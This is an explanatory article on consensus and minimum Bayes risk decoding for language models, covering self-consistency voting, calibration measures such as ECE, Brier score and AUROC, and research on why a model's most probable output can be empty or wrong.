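# Consensus-based decoding for more truthful and better-calibrated language model answers

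## What are consensus decoding, truthfulness and calibration?

Consensus decoding chooses a language model's answer by running the model on the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and returning the output that agrees best with the others. The best-known version is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model writes several chains of step-by-step reasoning, and the method returns the most common final answer. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed that choosing the most common answer is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that can also give credit to answers that are similar but not identical.

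The argument for treating agreement among a model's own samples as evidence of truth is that random errors scatter over many wrong answers while correct answers coincide, so an answer that recurs is probably right. This assumes that nothing pushes the errors toward the same wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning chains, even when they differ, should agree on the final answer more than incorrect chains do. The assumption predates language models and comes from work on the wisdom of crowds. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) state it as a requirement that errors be at most weakly correlated, and argue that language models do not meet it.

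Even a modest correlation between models' errors makes their combined votes much less informative. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judged other systems' outputs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten together carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This figure fits the usual formula for n equally correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. By the same formula, a hundred such judges would carry less information than five independent ones.

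Repeated samples from one model differ from a panel of judges because they all come from the same distribution. The samples for any given question are statistically independent, but the distribution may favor a wrong answer. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4, a majority vote over a hundred samples is more likely to select the wrong answer than a vote over ten.

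### How a model's probabilities become text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out, these next-token probabilities fix the probability of every possible output, because they multiply along the string. For a prompt x and an output y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

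p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Given a prompt, a language model therefore defines a probability distribution over strings. Producing one string from this distribution is a separate step called decoding, which can be done in several ways.

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, which can miss the most probable string. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a string of probability 0.24, while the best string starting with B has probability 0.36. *Beam search* reduces this problem by keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial strings at each step. With a beam of two, it would find the 0.36 string here. Beam search approximately searches for the mode, the single most probable output,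 which is often a poor answer.

*Random sampling* draws each token according to its probability, appends it to the text and draws the next. Without adjustment, this produces each complete string with the probability the model assigns it, so a large set of samples approximates the model's distribution. A single sample can still be bad. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token output will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Most systems therefore exclude the least probable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95.

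*Temperature*, written T, controls how spread out the draws are. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. As T falls toward zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and as T grows, all tokens approach equal probability. For example, token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2.

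Temperature changes how often samples agree, which matters when agreement is used as a measure of confidence. If those three tokens are the possible answers to a question, the leading answer takes about 78% of the samples at the low temperature and 47% at the high one, even though the model, the question and the ranking of the answers are the same. A report of "80% agreement" therefore means little unless it also gives the temperature and cut-off.

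Users cannot always choose these settings. According to Aboulalaâ, beam search has disappeared from conversational systems as of 2026. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs default to a temperature of 1.0, DeepSeek documents 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.95, and several frontier models now reject any setting other than the default.

Two samples can give the same answer in different words, so samples have to be grouped by meaning before votes are counted. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris, which are all the same answer to a question about the capital of France. They use a second language model to reduce each output to a short standard answer, which groups the strings into answer classes. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings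 in it. Agreement, the share of samples that fall in the most common class, estimates that class's probability, but only roughly when there are few samples. If the leading class has a true probability of 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.14 with ten samples and about 0.06 with fifty.

### True about the world, or true to a source

Training adjusts the model's probabilities to fit a body of text, without reference to facts. In Aboulalaâ's account, a high probability therefore shows that a statement agrees with that text, but not whether it is correct, so a false sentence that many people write is also probable.

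"Truthful" can also mean two different things. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) separates outputs that conflict with verifiable facts about the world, such as a wrong historical date, from outputs that conflict with a text the user supplied, such as a summary with details that aren't in the article. The first are failures of factuality and the second are failures of faithfulness, but much of the literature calls both "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how that word widened from content without support in the input to almost any fluent falsehood.

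Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use questions about the Olympics to show that truthfulness differs from faithfulness to a source. In one case, a document states that the 2024 Summer Games took place on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document. In another, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Games, which was correct when the data ended but is false now. Bang and colleagues do not call this second answer a hallucination, because it matches the model's training data.

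The Tokyo case is more instructive for consensus decoding. The samples all come from a model trained on outdated data, so every one may name Tokyo. They would then agree completely on a false answer.

### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

Suppose a system returns the majority answer and the level of agreement, which it uses as a confidence score. People who call such a system "better" may mean any of three things.

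The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions the system gets right. Voting can raise accuracy only where the majority answer is right and a single sample would often be wrong.

Discrimination is how reliably right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. A hospital that can have a doctor check only a tenth of the answers needs discrimination, because it wants that tenth to contain the errors.

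*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of calibration: of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Someone weighing the harm of acting on a wrong answer against the harm of doing nothing needs calibrated odds, which a good ranking doesn't provide. Calibration also depends on the event being predicted. A model can give excellent odds on which token comes next, which it was trained to predict, but poor odds on whether a statement is true.

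A predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still offer no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

### The measures

An invented example shows how the common measures work. A model answers ten questions, with ten samples for each. On five of the questions, nine of the ten samples agree, and on the other five, six agree.

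| Agreement | Questions | Majority answer right | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Accuracy is 50%.

A *reliability diagram* plots confidence on the horizontal axis against the observed share of correct answers on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated score lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Here the two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.2), lie 0.1 and 0.4 below the diagonal.

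*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

In the example, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, where zero would be ideal. Ten bins of equal width are common, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses them for agreement-based confidence, but the result depends on how the bins are chosen. A system can also easily game the measure by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, which gives an ECE near zero.

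In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured agreement over 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Average agreement was 0.89, the majority answer was right 48% of the time, and the ECE was 0.41. The ECE equals the gap between average agreement and accuracy, as one would expect if agreement exceeded accuracy at every level of agreement.

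The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.9, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. The average over the ten questions is 0.245. A constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, so by this measure the agreement numbers, used unadjusted as confidences, are barely better. The Brier score is harder to game than ECE, because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

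*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, counting a tie as half a win. Random confidences give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 25 such pairs, of which 16 win, 8 tie and 1 loses, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.8. The score therefore ranks answers rather well, even though it looked nearly worthless by the Brier measure.

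The *risk–coverage curve* applies to systems that may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the share of questions the system answers and selective risk as its error rate on those questions. To draw the curve, one sorts the questions by confidence and measures the error rate on the most confident fraction, then on larger fractions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) draws it this way for language models. In the example, the risk is 20% when the system answers only the high-agreement half and 50% when it answers everything.

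### A perfect ranking with the wrong odds

In another case, the model again gets five of ten questions right, but every right answer has agreement 0.9 and every wrong answer has agreement 0.8. The right answer has the higher agreement in all 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 1. A system that accepts only answers with agreement above 0.85 will make no errors on these questions. Yet the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, and the Brier score is 0.325, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. A user who takes an agreement of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being right will be misled, because every answer with that agreement is wrong.

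*Calibration*, a paper on clinical risk models, describes algorithms that are good at discrimination, or separating higher-risk from lower-risk patients, but overestimate everyone's risk. It also notes that reviews find far fewer checks of calibration than of discrimination.

Miscalibrated scores that rank answers well are easier to fix than scores that rank them badly. Guo and colleagues describe histogram binning, which groups scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin on a separate set of questions. In this case 0.9 would become 1 and 0.8 would become 0. The method needs questions with known answers that resemble the ones to come, but people often turn to consensus because they have no such answers. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it cannot fix a bad ranking.

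Developers publish little that would help users judge a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety scores but no measurement of calibration.

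## Why can a model's most probable output be a bad answer?

Suppose a model gives each token of a good 50-token answer a probability of 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the model also gives a 1% probability to stopping immediately, the empty output is about twice as probable as this answer. If the other 99% of the probability is spread over good answers that are each as improbable as this one, the empty output is the mode, the single most probable output. A rule that returns the mode will then always return nothing, although random sampling would do so only about once in a hundred draws.

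The most probable long sequence can be very different from a typical one. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, it will land heads between 50 and 70 times about 97% of the time. But the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every flip.

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding is any rule that tries to return the mode, as beam search does approximately.

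### How translation researchers found the problem

In the statistical translation systems that came before neural networks, a wider beam usually gave better translations, or at least no worse ones. Koehn and Knowles reported in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that quality in neural systems instead rose up to some beam size, usually between 30 and 50, and then fell, mainly because the translations became shorter. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) named the effect and put the turning point lower, at a beam of 5 or 10.

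*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a Russian–English system that lost more than 20 points of BLEU when the beam grew from 10 to 1,000. (BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference.) With the wider beam, 37.3% of the translations were empty. Adding a bonus for each output word, tuned for that beam size, recovered most of the lost points.

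*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, separates search errors, where the decoder misses the most probable translation, from model errors, where the model assigns a higher probability to a worse translation. Wider beams make fewer search errors but produced worse translations, which suggested model errors. Nobody could be sure, though, without knowing the model's true most probable translation.

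Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute a translation model's most probable output. Adding a token to a partial translation multiplies its probability by a number below one, so the probability can only fall. Once a partial translation is less probable than a complete translation already found, none of its continuations can be the most probable output, so the search can skip them. This made exact search feasible, though slow, for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set.

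| Method | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search worked well because it usually failed to find the most probable translation. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

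Ruling out the empty string didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were only slightly longer than that minimum. When they instead fixed the length to that of the beam search output, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 BLEU on the part of the test set they could search this way. They concluded that the model has a built-in bias toward short translations.

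### Is the model at fault, or the decision rule?

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, disputed this reading. A mode is only one string, so we can infer little from it about the rest of the distribution. For example, an empty mode doesn't show that the model underestimates the average length of translations. They argued that we should judge the model by random samples from it.

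In one study, researchers trained translation models between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions. The German models learned from about 5.9 million sentence pairs, and the others from very few. The researchers then compared samples, beam search outputs and human references on length, word choice and word order. The samples matched the references fairly well on length, while the beam search outputs were usually too short. The samples were also closer to human text on most of the other statistics.

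Next they drew 1,000 samples for each input and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. They did this for sentences held out from the training data and for separate test sets. The Nepali and Sinhala test sets came from a different domain than the training data.

| For 1,000 samples per input | Held-out sentences, all languages | Test set, German | Test sets, Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
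| Average share of total probability covered | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Inputs whose beam search output appeared among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |
| Inputs for which all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |

Beam search therefore often returned something that the model would rarely produce. The empty string was even rarer. It appeared at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test inputs, depending on the language pair, and for those inputs it averaged 1.2 appearances per 1,000 samples. Eikema and Aziz accepted that the empty string might well be the mode in many of these cases. They argued that the mode has so little probability that it is close to arbitrary, and that choosing it makes sense only if any translation that doesn't match the right one word for word is worthless.

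The last row of the table also shows a problem for voting. If all 1,000 samples differ, each string gets one vote and there is no majority. A consensus method for long outputs needs a way to recognize when two different strings partly agree.

A single random sample scored worse than the beam search output on average, in some cases by a wide margin. But the best of 30 samples, as judged against a reference translation, usually matched or beat beam search. The samples did contain good translations, but finding them required a decision rule. Eikema and Aziz proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding, which doesn't need a reference and was competitive with beam search.

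The argument that the model is at fault rests on how it learns. Stahlberg and Byrne cite an argument by Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016) that training on one token at a time makes a model underestimate how much more probable the correct translation should be than a shorter one. Yoshida also describes supporting experiments by Shi and colleagues (2020), who suspected that models produce empty translations because they use the same end-of-text token at every position. When they gave each position its own end token, beam search produced far fewer empty translations. The decision rule can't be the only cause if changing the model's vocabulary removes much of the problem.

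Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) showed in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model can have a bad mode, or most probable output. Suppose a small share ε of the training data is spread evenly over 10 junk strings, and the rest is spread evenly over N good ones. A model that has learned this distribution exactly gives each junk string a probability of ε/10 and each good string (1 − ε)/N. If a short sentence has 20 good translations, each is more probable than any junk string as long as ε is below one third. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable abstracts, ε would have to be below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. One junk example in a trillion would then make the mode junk, though a person drawing samples would almost never see it.

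Real training data contains far more junk than that. In Europarl, a widely used translation dataset of European Parliament proceedings, Yoshida found that about 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs have a German text but an empty English one. That is roughly 1 in 256, or 1 in 2⁸. A sentence that gives its translator more than eight free two-way choices has more than 256 equally good translations, so each is less probable than the empty string.

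If developers filter empty texts out of the training data, a model that still gives them some probability is strictly in error. Yoshida argues that this error is reasonable, because the data also contains translations that stop after a word or two, and a model can generalize from those to stopping immediately. Both explanations probably hold to some degree. Which one contributes more matters little for consensus decoding, because an output that appears once in a thousand samples and resembles none of the others will not win a vote.

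### The number of good outputs matters

If a bad output can be the most probable because probability is spread over many good ones, tasks with few good outputs should not have this problem. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar tested this in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) by training the same kind of network on translation and on correcting grammatical errors. A sentence has many translations but only a few sensible corrections. They confirmed this difference by measuring how many edits it takes to turn one human reference into another.

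The beam search curse appeared only in translation, where quality peaked at a beam size of 4 and then dropped sharply. In grammar correction, quality leveled off at a beam size of about 10. Beyond that size, beam search found the mode (the most probable output) for every sentence, whereas in translation it still missed more than 20% of the modes with a beam size of 500. The most probable correction held 40% of the total probability on average. In translation, even the top 1,000 candidates together reached half of the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences. Both tasks used the same network design, so the difference must come largely from the task.

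Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search for the mode, the most probable output, to general-purpose language models. They used LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, and two versions of it tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. On 1,000 prompts, the mode was empty for 70.7% under LLaMA, 16% under Alpaca and 7.7% under Guanaco. Some of the other modes had different faults, such as repeating the prompt. LLaMA's non-empty modes mostly came from prompts that asked for a fact with a single answer, while the tuned models' empty modes generally came from open-ended prompts.

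To look past the empty string, they also searched for the most probable output of a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, a translation model's most probable output overall was the empty string. Its most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people," which is accurate and fluent but only about a fifth as probable as the empty string. In general, once the required length was long enough for a full sentence, the most probable outputs were nearly always fluent and on topic, although the search took too much computation to test lengths beyond 12 tokens.

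This result weakens one part of Eikema and Aziz's argument, that the mode is arbitrary because it has so little probability. These length-restricted modes have even less, yet they are good translations. Low probability alone therefore doesn't make a mode bad, but it does allow a repeated junk output to become more probable than any good one.

For longer outputs, Yoshida and colleagues used a trained classifier to steer LLaMA's beam search away from bad text. Human raters preferred the steered output for 55% of prompts and the ordinary output for 30.5%, with ties on the rest. The classifier's training labels came from a model that scores general quality, so the steering may have improved the output in other ways besides avoiding bad text.

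Choosing the most probable output, or mode, has an advantage over sampling when errors are varied instead of repeated. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. The most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling is the most likely choice for every word. A random sample has ten errors on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. Choosing the best of a few dozen samples could reduce the errors but would be very unlikely to remove them all.

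### More peaked distributions

Exact search has revealed the modes of 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. The evidence on later models is less direct because it covers how concentrated their distributions are, not what their modes contain.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured this with a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. A branching factor of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. The estimates came from 50 samples per prompt, mostly for models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Instruction tuning and related training cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as ten at the start of an output, for example from 12 to 1.2.

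How much this improves the mode depends on the answer's length. The effective number of outputs is the branching factor raised to the power of the number of tokens. With a constant branching factor of 1.2, a five-token answer has about 2.5 effective alternatives, so its mode would usually hold a good share of the probability. A 100-token answer would still have about 80 million. A tuned model can therefore look almost deterministic at each token and still spread its probability over a huge number of complete strings.

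Yang and colleagues also tested how sampling settings affect accuracy on science and mathematics questions. Going from a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.9 to unadjusted sampling lowered the accuracy of the Llama 3 70B base model from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of its instruction-tuned version only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Tuning did not always limit the drop this well. A tuned 8-billion-parameter model fell from 63.0% to 50.5%. All five models they tested did best with the settings that favor probable tokens, so the translation results may not fully apply to question answering. When there is a fixed set of answers to choose from, staying close to what the model finds probable seems to help, although sampling at a temperature of 0.6 is still very different from searching for the single most probable output.

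Even without this training, a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs when answers are short. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten samples for each of 2,000 trivia questions from the 4-billion-parameter base version of Google's Gemma 3. Where the answers were short, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. For 22.7% of all the questions, the ten outputs found by beam search together held more than 84% of the total probability. The most probable output in such cases is an answer the model gives regularly, unlike the empty translation that turns up once in a thousand samples.

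### One answer, many wordings

The mode can still mislead on short questions, because it is a single string and an answer class can contain many. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and a model gives these probabilities:

- "Sydney": 0.30
- "Canberra": 0.22
- "It's Canberra.": 0.18
- "The capital of Australia is Canberra.": 0.15
- everything else: 0.15

The mode is "Sydney", which is wrong. But the answer class for Canberra has a total probability of 0.55, which would be the largest even if everything in the last line also meant Sydney. The model gives the right answer more often than any other, but a rule that picks the most probable string returns "Sydney".

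*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this effect in multiple-choice tests where the model never sees the options and a program picks the one to which the model gives the highest probability. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the test offered "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", "Canada" had the higher probability, only because people rarely write the correct answer as "U.S. of A."

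One remedy is to divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". This offsets the penalty for rare wordings. For the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on a test of common-sense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%, but it lowered accuracy on some other tests. On one that involves choosing the right ending for a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%.

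Higher accuracy after such a correction doesn't prove that split probability caused the original errors. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when it could have. They define the split as the total probability of all wordings of the options, minus the probability of the wordings that the test actually lists. Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so this quantity is hard to measure, but it has a ceiling. It can't exceed the probability that falls outside the listed options. The split therefore cannot have changed the model's choice if

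1 − (total probability of the listed options) < (probability of the top option) − (probability of the runner-up).

For example, if the top option has probability 0.55 and the runner-up has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if the runner-up's other wordings accounted for all of that, its total would be only 0.45.

Showing the options in the prompt moves most of the probability onto them. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt also included two worked examples, the split could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' answers on any of three tests. Accuracy didn't always improve, and for some base models it fell. So split probability explains few of the errors on multiple-choice tests that show the options.

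Open questions have no list of options to fix the wording of each answer, so the practical way to estimate an answer's total probability is to count the samples that give that answer in any wording, as consensus methods do. This matters most when the model reasons before answering, because a huge number of different chains of reasoning can end in the same answer, each with a tiny probability. The most probable single chain may lead to one answer even though most of the probability is on chains that lead to another.

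Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings can't help when the wrong answer has the larger total. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports tests on more than 22,000 factual questions in which instruction-tuned models sometimes gave a fabricated answer a probability of 0.95 or more, which their base versions rarely did. Such an answer is both the most probable output and the answer with the largest total, so greedy decoding, beam search and majority voting would almost always return it.

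## How does minimum Bayes risk decoding work, and how is majority voting a case of it?

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns the candidate that would score best on average if the correct output were a random draw from the model. It uses a utility function u(y, h), which scores how well a candidate h would serve if y were the correct output. The rule averages this score over the model's distribution p(y | x) for the prompt x:

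MBR output = the h that maximizes Σ p(y | x) · u(y, h), summed over all outputs y.

The sum is the candidate's expected utility. In statistics, risk means expected loss, so if loss is the negative of utility, the candidate with the lowest risk also has the highest expected utility. Bertsch and colleagues trace the principle to eighteenth-century decision theory. Researchers applied it to parsing and speech recognition in the 1990s and to machine translation in the early 2000s.

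Ideally, the average would be taken over the true distribution of correct outputs, but nobody has that distribution. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) explains that MBR decoding uses the model's distribution instead and approximates it with samples. Drawing more samples improves the approximation of the model's distribution but does not bring that distribution closer to the true one.

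### A worked example

Suppose someone asks what year a bridge opened, and a model has five possible outputs. The table gives each output's expected utility under three utility functions.

| Candidate | Exact string match | Same year | Same year, with half credit for two matching digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| "It opened in 1932." | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
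| "I do not know" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "1923" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.475 |

The exact-match column is also the probability of each string. MAP decoding returns "I do not know", the most probable one.

The same-year utility is 1 if two outputs name the same year or if neither names a year, and 0 otherwise. Under this utility, each of the three phrasings of 1932 scores the sum of their probabilities, 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.17 = 0.55, so MBR decoding returns 1932. The three phrasings tie, so the system needs a way to choose among them, such as taking the most probable.

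The last utility gives half a point when two of the four digits match, as they do for 1932 and 1923. The answer 1932 still wins, with 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.65. The 0.55 is the model's total probability for 1932, so it can be read as the chance that 1932 is right if the model is well calibrated, but the 0.65 isn't a probability because it includes half credit for 1923. The half credit also moves 1923 from last place to second, although the model's probabilities haven't changed.

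"I do not know" is an awkward case because it can't be the year the bridge opened, yet the same-year utility treats it as a possible correct output with probability 0.25. If we leave refusals out of the average, 1932 scores 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73. We could also give a refusal a fixed credit of, say, 0.6, whatever the right year is. MBR decoding would then return "I do not know" if refusals stay in the average, because 0.6 is more than 0.55, and 1932 if they don't, because 0.73 is more than 0.6. That refusal would result from a deliberate choice about its value, whereas MAP decoding returns the same refusal only because the model splits its probability for 1932 over three phrasings.

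### From the rule to an algorithm

Summing over every possible string is impossible, so in practice MBR decoding works with samples:

1. Draw N outputs from the model as candidates.
2. Draw S outputs from the model as *pseudo-references*, which stand in for the unknown correct output. Often the same outputs serve as both.
3. Score every candidate against every pseudo-reference with the utility function.
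4. Average the scores of each candidate.
5. Return the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose ten samples for the bridge question contain "I do not know" three times, "1932" twice, "It opened in 1932." twice, "The bridge opened in 1932." once and "1923" twice. With these ten as both candidates and pseudo-references, the same-year utility gives 0.5 for 1932, 0.3 for the refusal and 0.2 for 1923. These are rough estimates of the true values of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, but their order is correct.

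The order of the arguments in u(y, h) can matter. For example, "in the 1930s" might earn half credit when the correct answer is "1932", because it is true but vague. With the two swapped, "1932" might earn no credit, because it is more specific than what is known if the best available answer is "in the 1930s". According to Sakai and colleagues, scores from common translation metrics such as BLEU also change when the candidate and reference are swapped, yet standard MBR decoding scores in only one direction.

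The pseudo-references have to represent the model's whole distribution, while the candidates only have to include a good output. In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) found that estimates of expected utility were biased when the pseudo-references came from top-p sampling or beam search instead of unmodified sampling. Those methods can help with generating candidates, because they produce a small set of promising outputs.

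The choice of candidates may matter more than the choice of utility. Bertsch and colleagues summarized news articles using samples at a temperature of 0.5 as candidates and BEER, a metric designed for translation, as the utility. MBR decoding beat beam search by about three points on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary. Earlier work with the same model, dataset and utility had found MBR decoding worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues think this was probably because the earlier candidates included the unmodified samples.

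Picking from a list of samples also limits the method, because the best possible answer may not be on the list. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the best response can be computed directly for many kinds of structured answer. It reports better results from this than from choosing among samples, often with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of samples.

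This makes the choice of utility more important. If the penalty for a wrong year is the square of the error, the best response is the average year. For the bridge, the average without refusals is (0.55 × 1932 + 0.20 × 1923)/0.75, or about 1930. The model never gives that year, and it is wrong if either of the model's two dates is right. A squared penalty would make sense for estimating a temperature, where being close is nearly as good as being right.

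### What it costs

With N candidates and S pseudo-references, the algorithm calls the utility function N × S times. If the same samples serve as both, the number of calls is the square of the number of samples. Eikema and Aziz used up to 405 samples per sentence, which takes 164,025 calls. They found that translation quality kept rising with more samples, so MBR decoding did not show the equivalent of the beam search curse, in which translations get worse as the beam gets larger.

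They also found that adding candidates is a better use of the calls than adding pseudo-references. With 1,005 candidates and 100 pseudo-references, the number of calls fell to 100,500 and the translations scored higher in all the language pairs they tested. Another of their methods ranks a large set of candidates with a utility that takes little compute, then applies a more compute-intensive one only to the best of them.

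*Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning* (Cheng and Vlachos, 2023) reduces the number of calls to the utility function by dropping weak candidates early. The method starts with as few as 8 pseudo-references and finds the leading candidate. It then resamples its current pseudo-references at random 500 times and counts how often each other candidate does at least as well as the leader. It discards those that almost never do, doubles the number of pseudo-references and repeats. In German–English translation, this cut the calls per sentence from 65,082 to 3,831 with no change in the average score. The utility was COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations.

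Another approach is to average the pseudo-references first and score each candidate once, against the average. *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2024) did this with 1,024 samples per sentence, for which standard MBR decoding needs over a million scores. COMET turns each text into a list of numbers before comparing them, and these lists can be averaged. This doesn't work for utilities whose networks process the candidate and the reference together.

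| Method, with COMET as the utility | Seconds per sentence | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (no utility) | 0.2 | 73.17 |
| Standard MBR | 27.9 | 74.93 |
| Averaged references | 5.9 | 74.67 |
| Averaged references to pick 20 candidates, then standard MBR | 6.3 | 74.87 |

The quality score comes from BLEURT, which is separate from the metric used in decoding. Most of the remaining time is spent drawing samples, which faster scoring can't reduce. Cheng and Vlachos ran into a similar limit. Pruning cut the total time for 100 sentences from 398 seconds to 211, while beam search took 27.

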